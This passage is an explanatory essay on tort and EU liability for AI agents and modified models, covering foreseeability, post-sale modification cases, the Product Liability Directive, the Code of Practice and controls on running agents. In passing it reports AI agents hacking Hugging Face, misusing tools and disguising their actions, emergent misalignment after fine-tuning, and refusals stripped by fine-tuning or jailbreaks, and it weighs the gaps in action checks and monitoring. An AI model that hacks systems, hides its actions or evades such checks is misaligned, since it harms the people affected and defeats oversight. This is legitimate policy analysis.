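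The description also affects whether there was a breach. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses the formula to judge when a company may rely on an AI agent.

Suppose the home-care company would pay $20,000 a year to have a person confirm every cancelled order. Without that check, there is a 2% chance each year that a patient goes without supplies and suffers an injury costing $3 million. *P* × *L* is then $60,000, so leaving out the check is negligent. But if *P* is the chance of this exact chain of calls, say one in a million, *P* × *L* is only $3 and hardly any precaution is worth its cost. Describing almost any accident in enough detail makes *P* so small that failing to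 prevent it no longer looks negligent.

*Acting with AI* (2026) treats foreseeability as one of five considerations in deciding liability, along with control, authorisation, reliance and whether the agent departed from its assigned task. In the oxygen case, it might matter that the company had asked the agent to place orders and never to cancel them.

### Whether unpredictability should be an excuse

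Herbosch thinks existing law can deal with most harm that nobody predicted. Negligence law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and developers know that their systems make errors. Current systems also do specific tasks that go wrong in familiar ways, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash.

That last point is already out of date, because one agent can now buy oxygen, write code and manage a calendar. Herbosch accepts that more autonomous systems might cause kinds of harm that nobody can foresee. But a surprising event may still belong to a familiar category. Few people expected OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, but unauthorised hacking was a known risk of testing how well agents can hack.

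Proving causation may be harder for victims than proving foreseeability. Herbosch (2025) concedes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that it may be unclear whether an error came from careless development or would have happened anyway. Medical law offers a partial solution called *loss of chance*. Suppose a developer skipped a check that had a 40% chance of preventing a $1 million injury. The victim would normally receive nothing, because the check probably wouldn't have prevented the injury. Under loss of chance, the victim would receive 40% of the damages, or $400,000.

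Herbosch also suggests treating bad training data like a faulty part, for which a manufacturer is liable however careful it was. This would help someone harmed by a model trained on false medical records. It is less clear how to treat the datasets that Ye and colleagues found, which looked ordinary but still produced bad behaviour. If every dataset that produces bad behaviour counts as faulty, the developer is liable for almost every side effect.

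Abungu wants a larger change, because some claims may never reach a jury. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue at the duty stage that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed, the case would end before reaching a jury.

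Under Abungu's proposal, the judge would instead treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. The developer could still argue to the jury that it took reasonable care. The jury could also consider whether somebody had fine-tuned the model so heavily that its original developer should not be liable.

The main argument for this liability is that developers chose unpredictability. Engineers always leave some matters out of a design; the designer of a coffee machine, for instance, does not specify where the beans come from. Similarly, AI developers chose large neural networks, which are accurate but hard to interpret, and trained them to reach a goal without specifying how. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and thinks it unfair for a developer to use the results of those choices as a defence. US courts have long held that common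 practice can be careless, so the fact that the whole industry makes the same choices does not rebut the argument.

But the more transparent designs that Abungu mentions, such as decision trees and small networks, could not do what a modern agent does, so the developer had to choose between selling an unpredictable agent and selling none. If selling the agent is reasonable, the argument from choice is a better reason to make the developer pay for accidents than to call the developer careless.

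The proposal may also only postpone the developer's defence. Abungu would leave the proximate cause requirement unchanged, and a claim can fail that requirement because of an unexpected chain of events. In the oxygen case, the developer would lose the argument before the judge and then repeat it to the jury. Abungu replies that juries give both sides a fair chance, whereas the patient gets no chance if a judge dismisses the claim.

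### Liability without carelessness

According to Abungu, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants a broad reading of foreseeability at the proximate cause stage as well. A developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general type of risk, even if not the specific harm.

Weil would hold developers of the most advanced AI liable for harm even when they were not careless, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Anyone who does these things must pay for the injuries they cause, even after taking every reasonable precaution. This rule, called *strict liability*, applies to uncommon activities that can cause great harm even when people are careful. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarises the case for this approach, also proposes that courts award punitive damages more often. It acknowledges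 that these proposals are much more controversial than its account of current law.

The comparison with dynamite is hard to apply to a supply chain, because the person who sets off the explosion is strictly liable but the company that made the dynamite usually isn't. If a hospital supplier fine-tunes an open-weight model and the result injures a patient, a court would have to decide whether the dangerous activity was training the model, modifying it or using it. Few companies train leading models, but modifying and using them is common. Foreseeability would also still matter to some extent under strict liability, which normally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. For example, a tiger's owner is strictly liable if it bites somebody, but may not be if somebody trips over it while it is asleep.

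Herbosch fears that imposing liability too readily would discourage useful products, because much of their benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. A self-driving car, for example, may protect pedestrians as well as its owner.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence and develop it step by step, partly by borrowing the *malfunction doctrine* from product liability law. This doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. For example, a person whose new kettle explodes doesn't have to identify the faulty part. The doctrine would make claims easier to prove, but it works best when a product is unmodified. If three companies have fine-tuned a model in turn, a malfunction does not show which of them was at fault.

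Scholars also disagree about how much courts should be expected to do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung hold that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) objects in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability makes developers bear the cost of the risks they create, without a regulator having to list those risks first. However, a company can pay damages only up to what it owns or has insured.

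### Who could have found out

Testing helps a developer foresee harm, but it may later count against the developer. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people cannot foresee how AI will behave because its mistakes are unlike human ones. When Anthropic let its Claude model stock an office vending machine, for instance, the model filled it with tungsten cubes. Developers are better placed to discover such behaviour, but Rane says they have little incentive to look for it or to share what they find.

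Rane would judge each party by how responsibly it used what it knew about the system. The paper proposes that courts presume AI is less predictable than people. A developer could rebut this presumption with evidence such as independent tests on a representative sample of the system's actual uses.

Negligence law partly addresses wilful ignorance, because courts consider what the defendant should have known as well as what it did know. But this helps only if the injured person can show that a reasonable developer would have run a particular test. Developers also can't easily obtain a representative sample of uses for a model that strangers will modify.

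Two lawsuits in Florida suggest how courts may treat these arguments. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and intervened. In 2025 the jury held Tesla liable but assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver, so Rane is only partly right that the jury found Tesla's argument unconvincing.

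The other case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, began after the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a judge in 2025 dismissed some claims and let others proceed based on allegations about the product's design, its humanlike features, the foreseeability of the harm and each defendant's role. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true, so the ruling shows only that a claim of foreseeable harm from a chatbot can survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

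### Products that somebody altered after the sale

Courts have more experience with machines that customers have changed. In the 1970s, Gerald Robinson, 17, was working at a plastic moulding machine when his hand went through a hole his employer had cut in its safety gate. He sued the manufacturer. According to PastPaperHero's study guide *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Div. of Package Mach. Co*, the manufacturer's staff had seen similar machines with holes in their gates, and an expert described cheap, safer alternatives.

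Robinson lost *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* because, as Chief Judge Cooke (1980) held, a manufacturer is not liable in negligence or strict product liability if a later modification "substantially alters the product" and is the proximate cause of the injury. The manufacturer was not liable even though the employer's modification was foreseeable, as Baboulis (1981) states in the title of a law review note, *Products Liability*.

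The closest parallel in AI is a person who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals. The upstream developer can foresee this, but under *Robinson* it could argue that the person who removed the refusals is responsible. The rule fits hosted fine-tuning less well because it covers changes made after a product leaves the manufacturer's possession and control, and a hosted model stays in the developer's.

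*Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc* explains that New York recognises an exception for products that manufacturers deliberately make to permit or encourage use without a safety feature. A developer that publishes weights intends people to modify them, but letting them teach a model about discharge letters doesn't mean letting them remove its refusals, particularly if the licence forbids it. The exception would apply more clearly to a company that supplied a switch for turning the refusals off.

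A defence based on modification can also fail if the safety feature was poor to begin with. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the owner of a farm digger had removed its plastic shield after it wore out, and the machine later caught and severely injured Jessica Bowers. The court refused to clear the manufacturer automatically because there was evidence that the shield was defective, according to New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party's Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment*. Similarly, a hospital supplier might argue that a model's refusals were defective from the start if they disappear after harmless fine-tuning. The developer could reply that no known method makes refusals durable.

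In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), New York's highest court restated the *Robinson* rule but held that a manufacturer may still be liable for failing to warn. Luis Liriano, also 17, lost part of his arm in a supermarket's meat grinder after somebody had removed its guard. Hobart, the manufacturer, had sold the grinder without a warning and later learned that many customers were removing the guards. A warning label costs much less than a machine that nobody can alter. The court added that a manufacturer need not warn of dangers that are obvious or that the user already knows about.

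This distinction would matter a great deal for fine-tuned models. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals knows what will happen, so a warning would be pointless. A supplier that fine-tunes a model on ordinary letters may not know that this can weaken refusals, and the upstream developer could easily tell it to retest them in every language its customers use. Under New York law, the duty to warn can also cover dangers that a manufacturer discovers after the sale. A developer that learned of emergent misalignment in 2025 might therefore have to warn people who had downloaded its model in 2024, although it would not know who most of them were.

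Other states treat foreseeable changes differently. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case in which the court said that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect. A developer might therefore be liable in Ohio for harm from a modification that would have shielded it from liability in New York. The law is also unsettled on whether a model counts as a product, especially if the developer sells access to it as a service.

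### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024, expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

Foreseeability is part of the directive's test for a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it, and any ability it has to keep learning. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. This is close to Abungu's argument, but under the directive a manufacturer can be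 liable even if it was not negligent.

A manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. If it keeps control of the product, as with a hosted model, it must also keep up with what researchers learn after the launch. Member states may exclude this defence.

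Suppose a company fine-tuned a programming assistant on insecure code in 2024, and the assistant later told a user to do something dangerous. The company could say that researchers did not report emergent misalignment until 2025. The user could reply that anyone could have discovered it earlier by asking the assistant a few questions about subjects other than programming. The company's defence should be stronger if no available test could have revealed the defect than if nobody thought to test for it. So a developer may still be liable for a side effect that it could not have predicted but could have found by testing.

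### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. That person or company is not liable for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect. The original manufacturer remains liable for substantial modifications within its control, which can include changes that a system makes to itself by learning.

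Hacker and Holweg propose that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act by substantially modifying a system or model should automatically count as a new manufacturer under the directive, if they also meet its other conditions. The directive refers to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial modification", and they consider the AI Act the most specific such law for AI. Without this rule, the meaning might depend on whether the AI was built into a consumer product or sold separately.

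A single definition of substantial modification would be simpler for companies, but it has an odd consequence for the people they injure. The AI Act does not count foreseen changes to a high-risk system as substantial. Whether a patient can sue the hospital supplier as a manufacturer could therefore depend on how broadly another company drafted a document the patient has never seen.

Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing liability between the two companies by testing whether the original model produces the harmful output at a statistically significant rate. If it does not, only the modifier is liable. If it does, the original developer is liable, and if the modification also contributed, the injured person can claim from either company. Suppose the original model omits an allergy from 1 in 1,000 discharge letters and the fine-tuned version omits one from 20 in 1,000. Both companies would probably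 have contributed, though the modifier added most of the risk.

For hidden links like those that Hahm and colleagues planted, the test could implicate the modifier even though the cause was in the original training documents. A fairer test would also include fine-tuning the original model on other harmless data, to check whether the fault appears only with the supplier's letters.

The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. An applicant unfairly rejected by the recruitment agent in Paris would have to rely on national law. Hacker and Holweg point out that liability for discrimination is strict, so it would not matter whether the provider had foreseen the unfair test. For many other harms, the injured person must usually prove fault, and the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed law that would have made fault easier to prove.

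National courts can nevertheless hold a company responsible for outputs it did not predict. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on defamatory search terms that Google's autocomplete had suggested alongside people's names. The court held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew that a suggestion violated somebody's rights, but did not expect it to anticipate every suggestion. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to language models, including those that others have modified. A developer that hosts its model can respond to a complaint by blocking the output, but one that has published the weights can do little more than warn the people who have copies.

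## How duties can be divided when prediction is incomplete

Courts decide who pays after somebody is hurt, but regulators can act earlier by deciding who must test a model, restrict changes to it and monitor it in use. The upstream developer and the hospital supplier each have only part of the relevant information, so neither can do all of this work well alone.

Williams and colleagues compare three options: rules for upstream developers, rules for downstream developers, and no new rules beyond voluntary guidance and clearer tort law (the law of negligence and similar claims). A regulator can combine these options.

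### Rules for upstream developers

A regulator that concentrates on upstream developers has to supervise only a few companies, most of which have money and expertise. It could require them to test and limit modifications, turn away customers who have broken the rules before, write safe limits into their licences, and tell customers about a model's weaknesses. Many already do some of this voluntarily.

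One objection is that such rules would make developers too restrictive. A developer held responsible for its customers' changes may find it cheapest to forbid most of them. The hospital supplier could then lose the right to fine-tune, and a security firm might be unable to adapt a model to defend its clients' networks. Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, because a developer may have to store its customers' conversations for long periods to spot dangerous changes, and a hospital's conversations contain patient records.

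Open-weight developers cannot monitor other people's copies of their models or cut off access to them, so a strict duty to do so would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Small firms that cannot afford to train their own models would then lose a cheap alternative to the large companies' services. Researchers would lose the models they used for most of the fine-tuning experiments that revealed side effects.

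This objection is much weaker against duties that a developer can carry out before release. An open-weight developer can still test how dangerous its model could become, publish the results and warn that harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusals. Williams and colleagues therefore want the required measures to depend partly on how the developer releases the model.

Upstream rules also give the regulator no direct power over someone who makes a dangerous version of a model. Williams and colleagues point out that an upstream company could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company is not allowed to use.

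### Rules for downstream developers

Direct rules would close that gap. They might require a downstream developer to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified version, repair any safeguards the changes weakened, and report incidents.

The case against this option is that many downstream developers lack the access and information to do the work. A developer that uses an API cannot inspect the weights or the original training data, and it may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Small companies would also find compliance expensive. Williams and colleagues expect some to leave the market and others to ignore the rules, because a regulator with so many companies to supervise is unlikely to catch them. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier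 that year, Hugging Face was gaining about 2,500 models a day.

But a supplier that has read thousands of discharge letters can foresee some failures that the upstream developer cannot. Williams and colleagues likewise think that a downstream developer may be able to foresee risks more easily when it modifies a model for one field. The lack of information is therefore a reason to make upstream developers share what they know, rather than to excuse downstream developers from testing.

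### The combination that Williams and colleagues recommend

Guidance and tort law cost the least and can cover risks that no regulator has listed. However, a careless company can ignore voluntary guidance, courts develop tort law slowly, and an injured person may be unable to find out how a model was built.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. For example, downstream developers should choose models that come with technical documentation and a way to report incidents, and upstream developers should label versions clearly and recommend tests for modified models. Any law on upstream developers should then require them to consider likely modifications when they assess risk. Rules for downstream developers would follow only if modified models caused enough harm despite these measures.

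Even then, the rules would apply only to someone who modifies an already regulated model and meets one of two conditions:

- They knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way.
- They have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability in a high-risk field, or the use of a great deal of computing power.

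These developers would have to register and show either that the modified model is still safe enough or that they have reduced the risk. They could show that the model is still safe enough by demonstrating that their changes do not undermine the upstream developer's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

This plan would spare most hobbyists, but it depends on what the modifier knows. If a supplier's harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in Korean, as happened in one experiment, the supplier may have no reason to suspect it and so no duty to check. A warning from the upstream developer would create that duty. To give the warning, the upstream developer has to know that the problem exists, but it doesn't have to predict which supplier will have it.

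### Testing both versions of a model

Hacker and Holweg propose a division of testing that they call *federated compliance*. The upstream developer runs standard tests on the original model, or *base model*, and publishes the results. The modifier repeats those tests on its own version and looks for differences, then adds tests for the setting where people will use it. In the hospital, the added tests might check whether letters list every allergy and whether the document store contains withdrawn guidelines.

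The comparison can reliably detect a difference only if the supplier tests enough letters. If fine-tuning raised the rate of letters with missing allergies from 1 to 20 in 1,000, the supplier would need about 450 letters from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate only doubled, to 2 in 1,000, the supplier would need more than 23,000 letters from each.

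The same comparison can help trace a fault later, but only if somebody has kept a copy of the base model. Companies regularly update and withdraw hosted models, so a copy may not exist. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary repository where upstream developers could deposit the original versions of their models. They also suggest a new law under which courts would presume that a developer who had not deposited its model was responsible for the fault. The developer could rebut this presumption by showing its evidence to a neutral expert in confidence.

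Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model either becomes a provider or has no duties for the model. Hacker and Holweg would also add a middle level. They would require a proportionate risk evaluation before release for substantial modifications, and only an internal analysis and documentation for minor ones. Small firms could use templates and codes of conduct, which would reduce their paperwork but generally not their liability.

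### Scoring possible failures

Hacker and Holweg recommend deciding what to test by using *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a method engineers use to find weak points in products and processes. A team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detectability. On a common version of the scale, each rating runs from 1 to 10, and a high detectability rating means the failure is hard to notice. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a priority score.

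The hospital supplier's table might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter omits an allergy | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| The letter quotes a withdrawn dosing guideline | 8 | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| The letter runs over one page | 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 |

The supplier would deal with missing allergies first. If it added a program to compare each letter with the allergies in the patient's record, the detectability rating might fall from 7 to 2 and the score to 9 × 3 × 2 = 54. The withdrawn guideline would then be the most urgent problem.

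The scores can mislead, because a rare but fatal failure (10 × 1 × 2) gets the same score as a constant but minor one (2 × 10 × 1). A sensible team would therefore look at every failure with a high severity rating, whatever its score.

A more serious limit is that the table omits any failure nobody has thought of. In 2024, a company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code would probably have listed security flaws in the model's programs, but it would not have listed the model telling users to electrocute themselves. Now that emergent misalignment has been discovered, the company could add a broad row for bad behaviour on subjects unrelated to code. Predicting the kind of failure is enough to add that row, but giving it an occurrence rating requires some idea of how often the failure will happen.

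Hacker and Holweg recommend filling in the table using *consequence scanning*, in which a team considers how a product could affect everyone with a stake in it. Considering patients' relatives as well as doctors may add some rows, but the result still depends on the team's imagination. Someone also has to watch after release for failures the team missed.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

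The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out both kinds of work for the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

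Signatories have to allow for modifications before they release a model. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Their testers must be able to get as much out of the model as likely attackers could. Signatories must also include a safety margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". In a report to the EU's AI Office, each signatory explains why the risk is acceptable and lists the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would stop being valid.

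The assessment must also cover any "other software into which the model may be integrated", as far as this is "reasonably foreseeable". A signatory must test its model with scaffolding and tools like those it expects people to use, including any it knows people already use with similar models. It must update its report if the risk assessment no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained "access to additional tools". If the signatory makes such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

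After release, signatories must "conduct appropriate post-market monitoring". The Code's examples include collecting users' feedback, searching public forums and code repositories, and recording breaches of the model's terms of use. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. They must tell downstream modifiers how to report serious incidents, although the Code does not require modifiers to report anything.

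The Code mostly requires developers to predict the effects of kinds of modification and the limits of those effects, and to look for mistakes afterwards. It doesn't require them to predict what every modification will do. However, the chapter's glossary doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable", so the developer makes the first judgement about what to consider.

The chapter's wording appears not to have changed in 2026, but the Commission can now enforce the underlying law. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

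The AI Office has also opened a channel where companies that build on other companies' models can complain about poor documentation or security, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This gives the hospital supplier some leverage if the upstream developer withholds information that the law requires it to share.

The AI Office still depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. Martino Lena objects that developers partly set their own definitions of safety. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds limited visibility into how developers monitor and respond to new evidence of biological risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's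 blog post.

Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. A company that is slow to recognize its model's involvement, as OpenAI was, therefore has longer to report the breach. The Code also doesn't cover every developer. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories in February 2026, and Meta was not among them.

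### Controls on agents while they work

Regulators have given less direction on agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the Commission's regulatory thinking as "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises companies to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's outside actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Whoever runs the scaffolding can then choose among three types of control:

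| Control | Gap in foresight it covers | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of approved tools | Tools that did not exist when the company assessed the agent | New uses and combinations of approved tools | The agent has to wait for new tools |
| A check before each action | Unexpected choices and inputs | Harm that the check's rules do not describe | Delays and false alarms |
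| Versioned records of tools and memory | Gradual changes that nobody predicted | The first harm, which has already happened | Storage, privacy risks and time to review them |

A list of approved tools barely hinders an agent with a narrow job. The discharge agent needs only a few tools, and a doctor would hardly notice if a new tool took two weeks to approve. The list would hinder a research assistant that must find unfamiliar databases much more. A list also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it already has, as OpenAI's agents did.

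A check before each action examines the call the agent is about to make, so the supplier doesn't have to foresee the steps that led to it. For instance, the scaffolding could block any letter not addressed to the patient's registered doctor. The check can still miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps, unless it also considers the agent's earlier actions.

Human checks quickly add up to a lot of time. Suppose the agent handles 50 discharges a day and makes eight calls for each. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each call, that would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Approving only the call that sends the letter would take 25 minutes, but 30 seconds is little time to read a letter properly.

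Software can check all 400 calls almost instantly, but false alarms may overwhelm the staff. Suppose one call in 10,000 is dangerous, and the software stops 90% of dangerous calls but also 2% of harmless ones. It would raise more than 200 false alarms for every dangerous call it stopped. A narrow rule about recipients should cause far fewer false alarms than a general search for suspicious behaviour, but it would catch fewer kinds of harm.

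Keeping records is the safeguard that slows the agent least. Saved versions of the model, the tool descriptions and the agent's memory might show, for example, that letters began going to the wrong clinic on the day an outside company reworded its tool's description. The supplier can't save the software behind another company's tool, but it can save what the tool returned. The scaffolding should write these records rather than the agent, because an agent may disguise its actions, as some of OpenAI's did. The records will also contain patient data that the supplier must protect, and they can help prevent harm only if somebody reviews them in time.

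The right combination depends on what the agent could do wrong. For the discharge agent, the supplier could accept a short list of tools, an automatic check of every recipient, a doctor's approval before each letter goes out and a full record. A research assistant with no access to patient data and no power to send messages could search more freely, with software checking its calls and a record kept for later review.
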